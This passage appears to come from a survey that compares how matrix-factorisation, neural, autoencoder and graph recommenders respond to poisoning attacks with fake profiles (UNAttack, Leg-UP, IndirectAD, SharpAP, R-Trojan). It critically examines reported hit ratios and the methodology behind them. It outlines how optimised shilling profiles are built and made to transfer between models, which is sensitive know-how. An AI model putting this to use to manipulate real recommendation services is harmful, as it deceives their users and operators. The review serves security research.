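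UNAttack raised the hit ratio more for BPR-MF than for NCF in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was the smallest attack on Amazon, after which the hit ratio was 0.1167 for NCF and 0.0993 for BPR-MF. The differences on MovieLens were tiny. With 2 per cent fake accounts, both models ended at 0.0247, a gain of about 18 users for BPR-MF and 16 for NCF.

The co-visitation attack supports the view better than UNAttack does. With 2 per cent fake accounts, its hit ratio on NCF was less than half its hit ratio on BPR-MF for both FilmTrust and Amazon. Random profiles show no such pattern, and on FilmTrust they raised the hit ratio to 0.0312 for NCF but only to 0.0079 for BPR-MF. On that dataset, NCF was more exposed than BPR-MF to random profiles but, at the two larger attack sizes, less exposed to crafted ones. This fits the idea that nonlinearity weakens crafted profiles, but not the broader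 claim that NCF is more robust to fake data of any kind.

Some of the figures are hard to believe. When random profiles attacked BPR-MF on Amazon, the hit ratio rose to 0.0874 with 1 per cent fake accounts but fell to 0.0132 with 2 per cent. Average and bandwagon profiles produced almost the same rise and fall. Doubling the number of accounts promoting an item should not make it much less visible, so the cause may be a misprint or an unstable training run. Chen and colleagues do not comment on the drop and report no repeated trainings, although Gabbolini and colleagues later found that BPR-MF's lists can change a lot between trainings on sparse data. The drop of 0.074 is almost as large as the gap of 0.082 between the two models under UNAttack in the same part of the table.

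Chen and colleagues designed UNAttack for a nearest-neighbour recommender, but it reached far more users with NCF on FilmTrust and Amazon. We would expect the opposite if crafted profiles lost their effect when the model changed, although Chen and colleagues do not say whether the targets were the same for both models. NCF was less exposed only on MovieLens. With 2 per cent fake accounts and random targets, UNAttack's hit ratio on the nearest-neighbour recommender was 0.1274 on FilmTrust, 0.0911 on MovieLens and 0.1794 on Amazon.

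Another of their tests, which involved no neural network, shows that a change of geometry can weaken fake profiles. Every attack became less effective when the nearest-neighbour recommender compared users by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity. Chen and colleagues explain that it is easy to make a fake profile point in the same direction as a real one but hard to place it close to the real one.

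Chen and colleagues attribute NCF's advantage over BPR-MF to its combination of linear and nonlinear parts. None of their experiments removes the nonlinear part, so this explanation is untested. The two models also differ in their training objectives, which are pairwise for BPR-MF and pointwise for NCF. Chen and colleagues also don't report how accurate either model was, and a poorly trained model might resist fake profiles because it learns little from any data. A better test would be to train NeuMF's dot-product branch alone, with the same objective and the same sampling of empty cells, and compare it with the full NeuMF.

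### Later comparisons

Later studies have not consistently found neural models more robust. In 2022 Lin and colleagues tested Leg-UP, an attack in which one neural network generates fake profiles and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They used WRMF as the surrogate and added 50 fake accounts to each dataset. The victim models included NeuMF, modified to predict ratings, and two forms of matrix factorisation, SVD and NMF, which allows only non-negative numbers in its embeddings. HR@10 after the attack was as follows.

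| Dataset | SVD | NMF | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.8575 | 0.2461 | 0.1833 |
| FilmTrust | 0.9588 | 0.3443 | 0.4546 |
| Amazon car products | 0.8776 | 0.1642 | 0.3333 |

NeuMF had a much lower hit ratio than SVD on all three datasets, but a higher one than NMF on two of them. The gap between the two forms of matrix factorisation is far larger than the gap between NMF and NeuMF, so whether the neural model looks robust depends on which linear model a study compares it with.

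The choice of surrogate seems to have mattered even more. Lin and colleagues also attacked recommenders for tools and groceries, again with 50 fake accounts.

| Surrogate | NeuMF, tools | NeuMF, groceries |
|---|---|---|
| Item-based autoencoder | 0.0157 | 0.0065 |
| SVD++, an extended matrix factorisation | 0.0169 | 0.0072 |
| WRMF | 0.5488 | 0.8561 |

The WRMF figures come from a separate test in which Lin and colleagues do not name the victim, but the results for the three earlier datasets are identical to NeuMF's, which suggests that the victim was NeuMF. If it was, profiles designed on WRMF, a linear model, worked very well on NeuMF, while profiles designed on another linear model hardly worked at all. With the two weaker surrogates, NeuMF was less exposed than either SVD or NMF, as the view predicts. But if a mismatch between linear and nonlinear models were the reason, profiles designed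 on the autoencoder, which is nonlinear, should have worked better on NeuMF than those designed on WRMF, and they worked far worse.

Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, directly contradict the claim that NeuMF is robust. They compared it with Soft-Impute, a linear method that approximates the rating table much as matrix factorisation does, and tuned both models. The attacker tried to demote a highly rated film on MovieLens-100K, using fake accounts numbering 10, 15 or 20 per cent of the film's ratings. They repeated each test on ten splits of the data and measured how far the film's predicted rating fell.

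Larger attacks did more damage to both models. Soft-Impute's results were almost the same on every split, whereas NeuMF's varied greatly. Archimbaud and colleagues call NeuMF "neither stable nor robust". NeuMF was also less accurate before any attack, with an average error of 0.81 stars against about 0.73 for Soft-Impute. In simulations with 300 users and 200 items, however, the typical effect on NeuMF was small in some settings and large in others, while Soft-Impute was strongly affected. These results count against the claim that NeuMF is robust in general. They do not test whether nonlinearity weakens optimised profiles, because the fake profiles in this study followed rules of thumb.

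*IndirectAD* tests optimised profiles, but on autoencoders instead of NeuMF. The attacker designs the profiles on WRMF and links the target to a "trigger" item that is easier to promote. If nonlinearity weakened such profiles, the attack should work best on WRMF. The results below are for fake accounts equal to 0.1 per cent of users.

| Dataset | HR@20, WRMF | HR@20, ItemAE | HR@20, Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
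| Amazon books | 1.14% | 0.76% | 0.76% |
| Amazon art supplies | 0.73% | 0.11% | 0.78% |
| Steam video games | 0.83% | 0.94% | 0.94% |

WRMF was the most exposed model only on the book data. On art supplies, the two autoencoders differed far more from each other than Mult-VAE did from WRMF. The attacks used only 9 to 15 fake accounts, and small differences between the results mean little. All the Steam figures are multiples of about 0.118 per cent, which suggests that they cover roughly 850 users and that the difference between 0.83 and 0.94 per cent is a single user.

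### The attacker's costs

Even if crafted profiles can work on neural recommenders, designing them may take a lot of memory and computing time. Tang and colleagues found the exact gradient demanding to compute even for WRMF, and it takes more of both on a larger network.

Attackers can reduce this computation in several ways. Lin and colleagues followed only the last training step when they computed the gradient. The survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a method that estimates the effect of fake profiles without retraining the surrogate, and attacks that train the surrogate in advance on data from other platforms. Xie and colleagues report that their search for profiles that transfer to other models added only about 5 per cent to the running time on MovieLens-1M.

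The attacker may not need to train a network. For an attack size of 2 per cent, Chen and colleagues generated the UNAttack profiles in about 9 minutes for MovieLens, 12 for FilmTrust and 28 for Amazon, on a computer with one graphics card. Those profiles led NCF to recommend the target to almost a third of Amazon users.

Attacks also weaken when the optimised numbers are turned back into clicks or whole stars, because the conversion loses information, as Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out in *RecAD*, a benchmark of attacks and defences. Lin and colleagues measured this loss by comparing simple rounding with a method that learns where to set the boundaries between star ratings. On MovieLens-100K, rounding reduced the hit ratio from 0.1833 to 0.0162 for NeuMF, and from 0.2461 to 0.0082 for NMF. The conversion can therefore ruin an attack, but it does not protect neural recommenders more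 than matrix factorisation.

The third drawback is unreliability. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Leg-UP achieved the highest HR@10 of all the attacks on Amazon games, at 0.1847. On Yelp, it lowered the target items' HR@10 to 0.0068, from 0.0114 without an attack. Wang and colleagues blame the method's training of three models at once, which can make the result depend heavily on the starting values. Because this instability comes from the attacker's own models, it would also affect an attack on matrix factorisation.

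The argument about computation therefore depends on how well profiles transfer. If profiles designed on a simple surrogate also work on a neural recommender, the attacker does not need to optimise on the network. The attacker must still find a suitable surrogate without seeing the victim model. In Lin and colleagues' grocery data, the wrong surrogate apparently reduced the hit ratio from 0.8561 to less than 0.01 for the same number of fake accounts.

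## The view that shared data matter more than architecture

The UNAttack profiles were designed for a nearest-neighbour recommender but also worked on BPR-MF and NCF, which suggests that architecture does not decide how well fake profiles work. One explanation is that every collaborative model learns which items the same people choose. If so, a profile that forges a link between items should have some effect on all of these models, and the size of the effect should depend mostly on the dataset, the target item's popularity and how the models are trained.

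### Links between items

The links can be counted before anyone trains a model. For two items i and j, the number of accounts that interacted with both is

C_ij = Σ_u y_ui y_uj

A fake profile that contains the target t and a filler item j adds one to C_tj, whichever model the service uses.

Suppose 20 real users have watched an obscure film, and none of them has watched a hit that has 500 viewers. Sixty fake accounts then click both. A simple item-based recommender compares the two films by cosine similarity:

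sim(t, j) = C_tj / √(C_tt C_jj)

The similarity rises from 0 to 60 / √(80 × 560), or about 0.28. If the target had 500 real viewers of its own, the same accounts would raise it to only 0.11. (These figures are invented.)

The fake clicks have a similar effect on models that don't compute this ratio, making real users who watched the hit more likely to see the obscure film. Matrix factorisation moves both films' embeddings towards those of the accounts that clicked both. Mult-VAE learns to give the obscure film a higher probability when the hit is in a user's row. NeuMF learns to score both films highly for the same accounts.

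*IndirectAD* makes this argument explicitly, describing its mechanism as "data-level rather than architecture-specific". To choose the trigger, the easily promoted item to which the profiles link the target, the attacker tries one round of optimisation for each candidate and keeps the one for which the loss falls most. The attacker then optimises the fake profiles for both items,

minimise α L_target + (1 − α) L_trigger

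with α usually set to 0.5, and places the two items together in the profiles. Real users who like the trigger should then receive the target as well.

To see how much the forged link contributes, the researchers varied the share of fake profiles that contained both items, using Amazon book data, ten fake accounts and WRMF as the victim. The target's HR@20 was 0.74 per cent when all the profiles contained both, 0.55 when 70 per cent did, 0.61 when half did and 0.40 when 30 per cent did. The overall decline fits the argument, but with standard deviations of up to 0.11 points, the order of the two middle values is meaningless. The absolute level is also uncertain, because another test in the same paper gives 0.40 per cent for what appears to be the setting that gave 0.74 here. WRMF was the only victim, so the test doesn't show that the link matters equally in a neural recommender.

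Adding more filler items to a fake profile does not necessarily make an attack more effective. Huang and colleagues varied the number of fillers in attacks on NeuMF and found no linear relation with the attack's success. They suggest that a short profile has little influence, while a long one may include useless fillers or even items that compete with the target for places on the recommendation list.

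If an attack transfers from one model to another because both train on similar data, the attacker needs data that resemble the service's. In the *IndirectAD* experiments, the attacker had data on half of the users, and the service trained on all of them. The researchers expect weaker transfer when the attacker has only data from an unrelated platform.

### Six victims trained on the same check-ins

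In 2020, Tang and colleagues tested how well optimised fake profiles transfer, using the Gowalla check-in data. They added 131 fake profiles (1 per cent of the 13,100 real users) to promote five target items, and measured success by the hit ratio in lists of 50.

The attacked models were WRMF, ItemAE, NCF, Mult-VAE, collaborative metric learning (CML) and item-based collaborative filtering (ItemCF). Like matrix factorisation, CML learns embeddings, but it scores a user and an item by the distance between their embeddings instead of the dot product. ItemCF has no embeddings and recommends items similar to those the user already has.

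Before the attack, the main victim models were almost equally accurate, with Recall@50 (the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top 50) between 0.286 and 0.291. ItemCF was less accurate, at 0.219. Poor training is therefore unlikely to explain differences between the main victim models, whereas Chen and colleagues' test of BPR-MF and NCF left that possibility open.

Tang and colleagues designed fake profiles using WRMF as the surrogate model. The profiles transferred well to the other models when they trained the surrogate by stochastic gradient descent, but mostly did much worse when they trained it by alternating least squares, the procedure that Hu, Koren and Volinsky introduced. Both versions use a dot product and fit the same weighted table, so architecture cannot explain the difference. This supports the idea that training can matter more than architecture.

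However, the result is about how the attacker trains the surrogate, so it does not show that a service becomes safer by training its own model with alternating least squares. The difference may also come from the attacker's calculation, since the usual gradient for alternating least squares omits how the fake clicks change real users' embeddings.

Profiles designed on ItemAE were especially effective against Mult-VAE, perhaps because both are autoencoders. This also counts against the view, since a surrogate of the same family should have no particular advantage if only the links in the data mattered. However, the two models differ in that ItemAE takes an item's column as input and Mult-VAE takes a user's row, and a single pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule. The result still suggests that optimised profiles depend on something about the surrogate's structure as well as the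 data.

Transfer also requires enough fake accounts. *IndirectAD* reran Tang and colleagues' attack on the book data with ten fake accounts, or 0.1 per cent. The attack put the target on nobody's list with WRMF or ItemAE, and reached 0.10 per cent of the intended audience with Mult-VAE.

### The target item's popularity

In Xie and colleagues' tests on MovieLens-1M, every attack did worse on unpopular targets than on popular ones, although the worked example suggests that obscure items should be easy to promote because a few fake accounts can outnumber their real audience. They suggest that an unpopular item's embedding lies farther from those of real users, which makes it harder to bring the item to the top of those users' recommendation lists.

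An item with few ratings has an embedding that is easy to move, but its predicted rating may start so low that a fake account can raise it considerably and still leave the item outside the top ten. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found unpopular films easier to promote than random ones, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite.

An item's popularity with the users an attacker targets can affect its vulnerability more than its overall popularity does. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) examined how user and item embeddings change when an attacker targets one cluster of similar users. Items with fewer ratings within that cluster were more vulnerable, and ratings from other clusters did not necessarily protect them. This is consistent with the formula for an item's embedding, which combines each rating with the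 embedding of the user who gave it. For example, a thousand ratings from fans of romantic comedies do little to determine a film's predicted ratings among horror fans.

*IndirectAD* varies both popularity and the victim model in the same experiment. The attacker used ten fake accounts to try to promote books to a randomly chosen third of users. The table gives the increase in HR@20 over the hit ratio without an attack, in percentage points.

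| Target's popularity | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of books | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Bottom half | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The largest increase is four to nine times the smallest when popularity varies within one model, but at most about three times the smallest when the model varies at one level of popularity. Popularity therefore made more difference than the choice between one linear and two nonlinear models. This is the most direct support for the view, but it comes from one dataset and very few fake accounts, and all the increases are below half a percentage point.

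The increases do not follow popularity exactly. With WRMF and ItemAE, the attack worked better on books in the bottom half than on those just above them. The researchers point out that they measured popularity over all users, which may differ from an item's appeal to the users the attacker wants to reach.

The attack's success also depends on which users it targets. When the attacker targeted a cluster of users with similar histories instead of a random third of users, HR@20 rose from 0.40 to 1.14 per cent for WRMF, from 0.28 to 0.76 for ItemAE and from 0.50 to 0.76 for Mult-VAE. A trigger item that suits everyone is easier to find when the users have similar tastes. The model that looked most exposed also changed, from Mult-VAE to WRMF.

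A user's level of activity has a less consistent effect. *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (2019) found that highly active users were more resistant than slightly active ones on MovieLens but less resistant on Yelp. Testing on only one of these datasets would have given a misleading rule about which users need protection.

### Size, shape and density

Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), in *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models*, tested the influence of the data more systematically. They drew 600 random samples from each of three large datasets, MovieLens-20M, Yelp and LFM-1b (music listening records converted to ratings). Each sample had between 100 and 2,500 users and between 100 and 2,500 items. On each sample, they attacked user-based and item-based nearest-neighbour recommenders and matrix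 factorisation with 100 factors. They used six kinds of fake profile built from simple rules, including random, average and bandwagon profiles, at three attack sizes, for a total of 97,200 simulated attacks.

They then fitted a linear regression,

ΔHR@10 = θ_0 + Σ_c θ_c x_c + ε

where ΔHR@10 is the increase in the target items' hit ratio, each x_c is a characteristic of the sample, θ_c is its estimated effect and ε is the unexplained remainder. They used six characteristics:

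- size, the number of users multiplied by the number of items
- shape, the number of users divided by the number of items
- density, the share of the table's cells that are filled
- how unevenly ratings are spread over items
- how unevenly they are spread over users
- the standard deviation of the ratings.

The first three are included as base-10 logarithms. The two measures of unevenness are Gini coefficients, which are 0 when every item or user has the same number of ratings and approach 1 when one item or user has them all.

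The doctoral thesis *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* reports results for attacks with 1 per cent fake accounts. The six characteristics explained between 66 and 91 per cent of the variation in the attack's success within a single dataset, and between 74 and 85 per cent when the researchers combined the three datasets. The table gives the combined estimates for random profiles, with a dash where the effect was not statistically significant.

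| Characteristic | User-based neighbours | Item-based neighbours | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.197 | −0.096 | 0.047 |
| Shape | 0.153 | 0.108 | 0.204 |
| Density | −0.729 | −0.550 | −0.253 |
| Unevenness over items | 0.728 | 0.439 | – |
| Unevenness over users | 0.552 | – | – |
| Spread of ratings | – | – | – |

Denser data made attacks less effective on all three models. With more genuine ratings, the similarities between users and between items are more accurate, so fake profiles distort them less. A higher ratio of users to items helped the attacker, perhaps because the target item has fewer others to outrank. The density result gives some independent support to Huang and colleagues' explanation for the high hit ratios on sparse Last.fm data, although only Huang's group studied a neural model.

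The effects of density and size depend on the model. Because density enters as a logarithm, each doubling corresponds to a drop in the attacker's gain of about 22 percentage points with user-based neighbours but only about 8 with matrix factorisation. A larger table made the neighbourhood models less vulnerable, which the thesis attributes to the greater supply of genuine neighbours, but it made matrix factorisation slightly more vulnerable.

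The thesis concludes that these effects are not specific to one domain, but its results for the separate datasets are less consistent. Denser data made matrix factorisation more vulnerable to random profiles in the Yelp samples, with an estimate of 0.393, compared with −0.274 for MovieLens and −1.047 for the music data. A service therefore cannot safely infer its exposure from density alone. The effect of size on matrix factorisation also changes direction, from 0.368 on Yelp to −0.368 on the music data.

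The researchers fitted a separate regression for each model, so the percentages of explained variation do not compare the effect of data with that of architecture. The figure of 84 per cent for matrix factorisation means that the data explain most of the differences between attacked samples when the model stays the same. It does not measure how much would change if the service replaced the model.

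The constant θ_0, the expected gain for a sample with average characteristics for its dataset, allows a rough comparison. Its values for random profiles were as follows.

| Samples from | User-based neighbours | Item-based neighbours | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-20M | 0.179 | 0.262 | 0.482 |
| Yelp | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.524 |
| LFM-1b | 0.717 | 0.715 | 0.688 |

On the music data, the three models were almost equally exposed, as expected under this view. On MovieLens, the attacker gained more than two and a half times as much against matrix factorisation as against user-based neighbours, but on Yelp the attacker gained least against matrix factorisation. The dataset affects both how well an attack works and how much the choice of model matters. An experiment on a single dataset could therefore support any of the competing views about architecture.

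None of the attacked models was a neural recommender, and Deldjoo and colleagues listed deep learning models as a subject for future work. Their fake profiles also followed rules of thumb. The effect of optimised profiles may depend more on architecture, as Tang and colleagues' result for the two autoencoders suggests.

### Transfer without equal harm

Fake profiles can transfer between models even if architecture matters. An attack that raises the hit ratio by 1 percentage point on one model and by 20 points on another has transferred, but the second model is far more exposed.

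The smallest attacks in *IndirectAD* affected three models very differently, although all three had learned from the same fake data. With five fake accounts and a random audience, the hit ratio for books rose from 0.008 to 0.328 per cent on Mult-VAE, but only from 0 to 0.023 per cent on ItemAE and from 0 to 0.012 per cent on WRMF. The gain on Mult-VAE was about 27 times that on WRMF, even though the fake profiles came from a WRMF surrogate.

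The order was reversed on the Steam data. With seven fake accounts, the hit ratio was 0.83 per cent on WRMF, 0.24 on ItemAE and 0.12 on Mult-VAE, probably seven users, two and one. These counts are too small to show that either architecture is safer. On MovieLens-1M, hit ratios varied between tests even without an attack. For Mult-VAE, they were 6.41 and 7.04 per cent, a larger difference than the 0.32 points that three fake accounts added.

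The choice of surrogate can also distort the comparison. If fake profiles built with ItemAE as the surrogate work better against Mult-VAE than against NCF, a test that uses only those profiles makes Mult-VAE look more exposed, even if a different attack would harm NCF just as much.

An experiment comparing the influence of data and architecture would have to vary both. Researchers could extend the approach of Deldjoo and colleagues by training equally well-tuned linear and neural models on every sample, attacking each with fake profiles generated with several surrogate models, and fitting one regression that includes the model and its interaction with the data. Without the interaction, the regression could miss a difference between two models if one is more exposed on sparse data and less exposed on dense data, because the two effects could cancel out on average.

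## What the same fake profiles do to different models

The most direct way to compare two models' exposure is to train both on the same poisoned data and measure how far the target item rises in each. Four studies published since 2024 do this with matrix factorisation and other kinds of model. Their results differ on which model is more exposed, partly because the comparison is easy to get wrong.

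### What a fair comparison needs

A hit ratio after an attack means little without a clean baseline, which is the hit ratio for the same items when the same model trains only on real data. Absolute and relative gains over that baseline can rank models differently. If fake profiles raise the hit ratio from 1 to 3 per cent on one model and from 5 to 8 per cent on another, the relative gain is larger on the first (200 per cent against 60), but the attacker reaches more additional users on the second (3 per cent of users against 2). Relative gains become meaningless when the baseline is close to zero, as it often is for obscure items.

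The models should also be about equally accurate, as they were in Tang and colleagues' Gowalla experiment, but few other studies have reported the accuracy of the models they attacked. Each result should be an average over several target items and repeated training runs, because recommendation lists vary from one run to the next.

To keep the choice of surrogate from favouring one model, researchers can repeat the test with a different surrogate, or use profiles built by a rule of thumb rather than fitted to any model.

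### Random and bandwagon profiles

*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), a preprint, compares a new method with random and bandwagon attacks. The researchers promoted unpopular items and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives HR@10 on MovieLens-100K as the number of users per thousand whose top ten recommendations included the target item. NGCF is a graph model with nonlinear layers, which LightGCN removed to simplify it.

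| Profiles | BPR-MF | NeuMF | NGCF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Random | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Bandwagon | 6.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |

Random profiles gained 2.3 to 2.6 users per thousand across the four models, and bandwagon profiles gained 4.0 to 4.6. The 95 per cent intervals are 0.2 or 0.3 either side of each figure, so the models were about equally exposed.

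The preprint also comes close to a comparison that the UNAttack experiment lacked, between NeuMF's dot-product branch trained alone and a model with nonlinear layers. On MovieLens-1M, bandwagon profiles raised the hit ratio from 0.9 to 3.4 per thousand for the branch alone and from 0.8 to 2.9 for NCF. On another MovieLens dataset, the ratio rose from 0.2 to 1.2 per thousand for the branch alone and from 0.5 to 2.0 for NeuMF. The nonlinear model was slightly less exposed on the first dataset and slightly more exposed on the second. All these gains are below half a percentage point, and optimised profiles might produce a larger difference between the models.

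### Profiles designed to survive a change of model

An optimised attack may exploit features of its surrogate model that other models do not share. When Xie and colleagues used Tang and colleagues' method to design fake profiles with WRMF as the surrogate, the top-10 hit ratio on MovieLens-1M rose by 32 per cent for WRMF but only 16 per cent for BPR-MF and 22 per cent for LightGCN. They call this overfitting to the surrogate and propose sharpness-aware poisoning (SharpAP) as a remedy.

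Ideally, the attacker would consider every model that fits the poisoned data well, find the one on which the attack works worst, and improve the profiles for that model. The average attack loss over all these models cannot exceed the worst, so lowering the worst also lowers a ceiling on the average. Nobody can search through all possible models, so SharpAP looks only at small changes to the surrogate. With θ* for the surrogate's trained parameters and δ for a change to them, the attacker looks for the fake profiles F that

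minimise max L_attack(θ* + δ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Each round has four steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the real and fake data to obtain θ*.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the parameters, and shift them by δ = ε g / ‖g‖. This is the direction in which the attack gets worse fastest.
3. Compute how the fake profiles should change to improve the attack on the shifted model.
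4. Adjust the profiles, keeping only the highest-valued items in each.

In an invented example, one set of profiles has a loss of 1.0 on the surrogate, rising to 3.0 after a small shift in the surrogate's parameters, and another has a loss of 1.2, rising to 1.5. An ordinary attack selects the first set, while SharpAP selects the second because that set's success depends less on the exact parameters.

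Xie and colleagues support the method with a bound. If the victim's parameters θ_v lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's, then

L_attack(θ_v) ≤ L_attack(θ*) + ε ‖∇L_attack(θ*)‖ + Cε²/2

where C limits how quickly the gradient can change. The first term on the right is the loss on the surrogate, and the second is its sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss rises nearby. The proof expands the loss around θ* and notes that its linear part cannot exceed the distance moved times the length of the gradient. By minimising the loss on the shifted model, SharpAP approximately minimises the first two terms together.

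The bound is useful only if the victim lies that close. Xie and colleagues argue that models trained on the same interactions should end up in a limited region of a common embedding space, but they do not measure the distance. There is reason to doubt this for models that use a dot product, because rotating all their embeddings together changes no recommendation. For example, a user and an item both at (1, 0) have a score of 1, and they keep that score if both move to (0, 1). Even two trainings of the same model can therefore end far apart. The experiments use ε = 0.05, which in the formula limits the combined movement of all the embeddings.

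The bound has no clear meaning for NeuMF, because the network's weights have no counterpart in WRMF and the distance between the two sets of parameters is undefined. The bound explains why a flat loss might help an attack transfer, but it does not guarantee transfer to a different architecture.

### Three models without nonlinear layers

When Xie and colleagues added the method to five existing attacks, the average hit ratio rose for every victim model on all three datasets. The following table shows only its effect on Tang and colleagues' attack, with WRMF as the surrogate. The number of fake accounts equals 1 per cent of real users, which is 60 on MovieLens-1M, 131 on Gowalla and 526 on a set of Amazon book data. HR@20 is the percentage of real users who see at least one of five random targets, averaged over ten runs.

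| Dataset | Profiles | WRMF | BPR-MF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | None | 6.14 | 2.94 | 4.17 |
| MovieLens-1M | Tang and colleagues | 7.43 | 3.33 | 4.91 |
| MovieLens-1M | With SharpAP | 7.83 | 4.34 | 6.42 |
| Gowalla | None | 1.19 | 1.45 | 0.99 |
| Gowalla | Tang and colleagues | 1.35 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| Gowalla | With SharpAP | 1.42 | 1.89 | 2.13 |
| Amazon books | None | 0.162 | 0.116 | 0.158 |
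| Amazon books | Tang and colleagues | 0.182 | 0.125 | 0.170 |
| Amazon books | With SharpAP | 0.193 | 0.140 | 0.188 |

On MovieLens, Tang and colleagues' fake profiles raised the hit ratio by 21 per cent for WRMF, 18 per cent for LightGCN and 13 per cent for BPR-MF. The attacker gained about 78 users on WRMF, 45 on LightGCN and 23 on BPR-MF, even though WRMF and BPR-MF differ mainly in their training objective. The difference between WRMF and LightGCN is uncertain, because the two gains are only 0.55 percentage points apart and the reported spreads over the ten runs are between 0.3 and 0.7 points.

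The order changed on Gowalla, where the hit ratio rose by 13 per cent for WRMF, 10 per cent for BPR-MF and 67 per cent for LightGCN. The spreads there were only about 0.05 points, so LightGCN's much larger gain is unlikely to be chance. On the Amazon data all three gains were small. Even with SharpAP, 526 fake accounts got the targets recommended to only about 17 more users on WRMF, 13 on BPR-MF and 16 on LightGCN.

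A better attack can also reverse the order of the models on the same data. With SharpAP, the MovieLens hit ratio rose by 28 per cent for WRMF, 48 per cent for BPR-MF and 54 per cent for LightGCN, so WRMF went from the largest relative gain under the older attack to the smallest. Xie and colleagues suggest that BPR-MF's pairwise objective makes the attack loss more sharply curved, which would give SharpAP more to improve, but they do not test this explanation separately.

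Changing the surrogate had a similar effect. When Xie and colleagues used LightGCN instead of WRMF as the surrogate for Tang and colleagues' attack, the gain on MovieLens fell to 14 per cent for WRMF and 6 per cent for BPR-MF but rose to 28 per cent for LightGCN. Between WRMF and LightGCN, the model used as the surrogate therefore looks more exposed. The SharpAP figures for the LightGCN surrogate are less trustworthy, because those for WRMF and BPR-MF match the figures from the WRMF surrogate in every published digit on two measures, which may be a copying error.

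None of the three models has a nonlinear layer, so nonlinearity cannot explain any of these differences. The differences show how much the objective, the graph, the dataset and the attack can change the result without nonlinearity. Two other victim models in the study, SGL and SimGCL, add contrastive training to a graph model, but they don't use a multilayer network to compute scores either.

### Attacks with fifteen accounts or fewer

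*IndirectAD* includes nonlinear victim models, the autoencoders ItemAE and Mult-VAE. Its fake profiles also come from a WRMF surrogate. The table gives the increase in HR@20 over the clean baseline, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Fake accounts | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 | 1.14 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Amazon books | 5 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Amazon art supplies | 9 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
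| Amazon art supplies | 4 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| Steam | 15 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Steam | 7 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| MovieLens-1M | 3 | 1.16 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| MovieLens-1M | 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Without the fake profiles, hit ratios were zero for books and Steam games, below 0.1 per cent for art supplies and between 5 and 7 per cent for MovieLens. WRMF had the largest gain in only three of the eight rows, although it was the surrogate. An autoencoder had the largest gain in the other five, so nonlinear layers did not reliably reduce the profiles' effect.

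Most of the differences between models amount to only a few users. All the hit ratios for books are multiples of about 0.095 per cent, which suggests an audience of about 1,050 users. On that estimate, ten fake accounts reached 12 users on WRMF and 8 on each autoencoder. Clean hit ratios on MovieLens also varied between tests by more than some of the gains, and the main results include no measure of spread.

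The length of the recommendation list can also change the comparison. With five fake accounts and a random audience for the book data, the effect on Mult-VAE was 27 times that on WRMF in the top 20, but only about twice as large in the top 50, at 0.48 points against 0.22. On WRMF, many of the targets had apparently risen to places between 21 and 50, which a top-20 measure does not count. With ten accounts, the top-10 hit ratio was between 0.17 and 0.19 per cent on all three models, whereas the top-20 hit ratio ranged from 0.28 to 0.50 per cent.

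How exposed each model looks also depends on the trigger item. With the attack's usual trigger, the two autoencoders, ItemAE and Mult-VAE, had equal hit ratios on the book data. When the researchers picked a trigger that already ranked higher among the intended audience than among other users, the hit ratio was 0.50 per cent on ItemAE, about twice the 0.26 per cent on Mult-VAE, and 0.53 per cent on WRMF.

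### Both attacks on both models

Huang and colleagues tested two attacks, their own and an older one by Li and colleagues, only on NeuMF. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems*, tested both on WRMF, NCF and LightGCN. They also introduced R-Trojan, an attack that generates fake ratings together with written reviews. Its surrogate model is a neural recommender that takes reviews as input. The three victim models use only interactions, and the researchers converted all fake ratings to ones and zeros before training the models.

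The number of fake accounts was 3 per cent of the number of real users, or about 43 for Amazon musical instruments, 88 for Amazon car products and 48 for a sample of Yelp. HR@10 after four of the ten attacks was as follows.

| Dataset | Profiles | WRMF | NCF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Random | 0.2649 | 0.1495 | 0.0602 |
| Instruments | Li and colleagues | 0.3904 | 0.1633 | 0.0893 |
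| Instruments | Huang and colleagues | 0.4383 | 0.2525 | 0.1509 |
| Instruments | R-Trojan | 0.5530 | 0.3382 | 0.1858 |
| Car products | Random | 0.1137 | 0.1043 | 0.0340 |
| Car products | Li and colleagues | 0.1563 | 0.1192 | 0.0589 |
| Car products | Huang and colleagues | 0.2094 | 0.1962 | 0.1102 |
| Car products | R-Trojan | 0.2693 | 0.2679 | 0.1536 |
| Yelp | Random | 0.0939 | 0.0784 | 0.0136 |
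| Yelp | Li and colleagues | 0.1082 | 0.0848 | 0.0246 |
| Yelp | Huang and colleagues | 0.1276 | 0.1159 | 0.0602 |
| Yelp | R-Trojan | 0.1852 | 0.1729 | 0.0926 |

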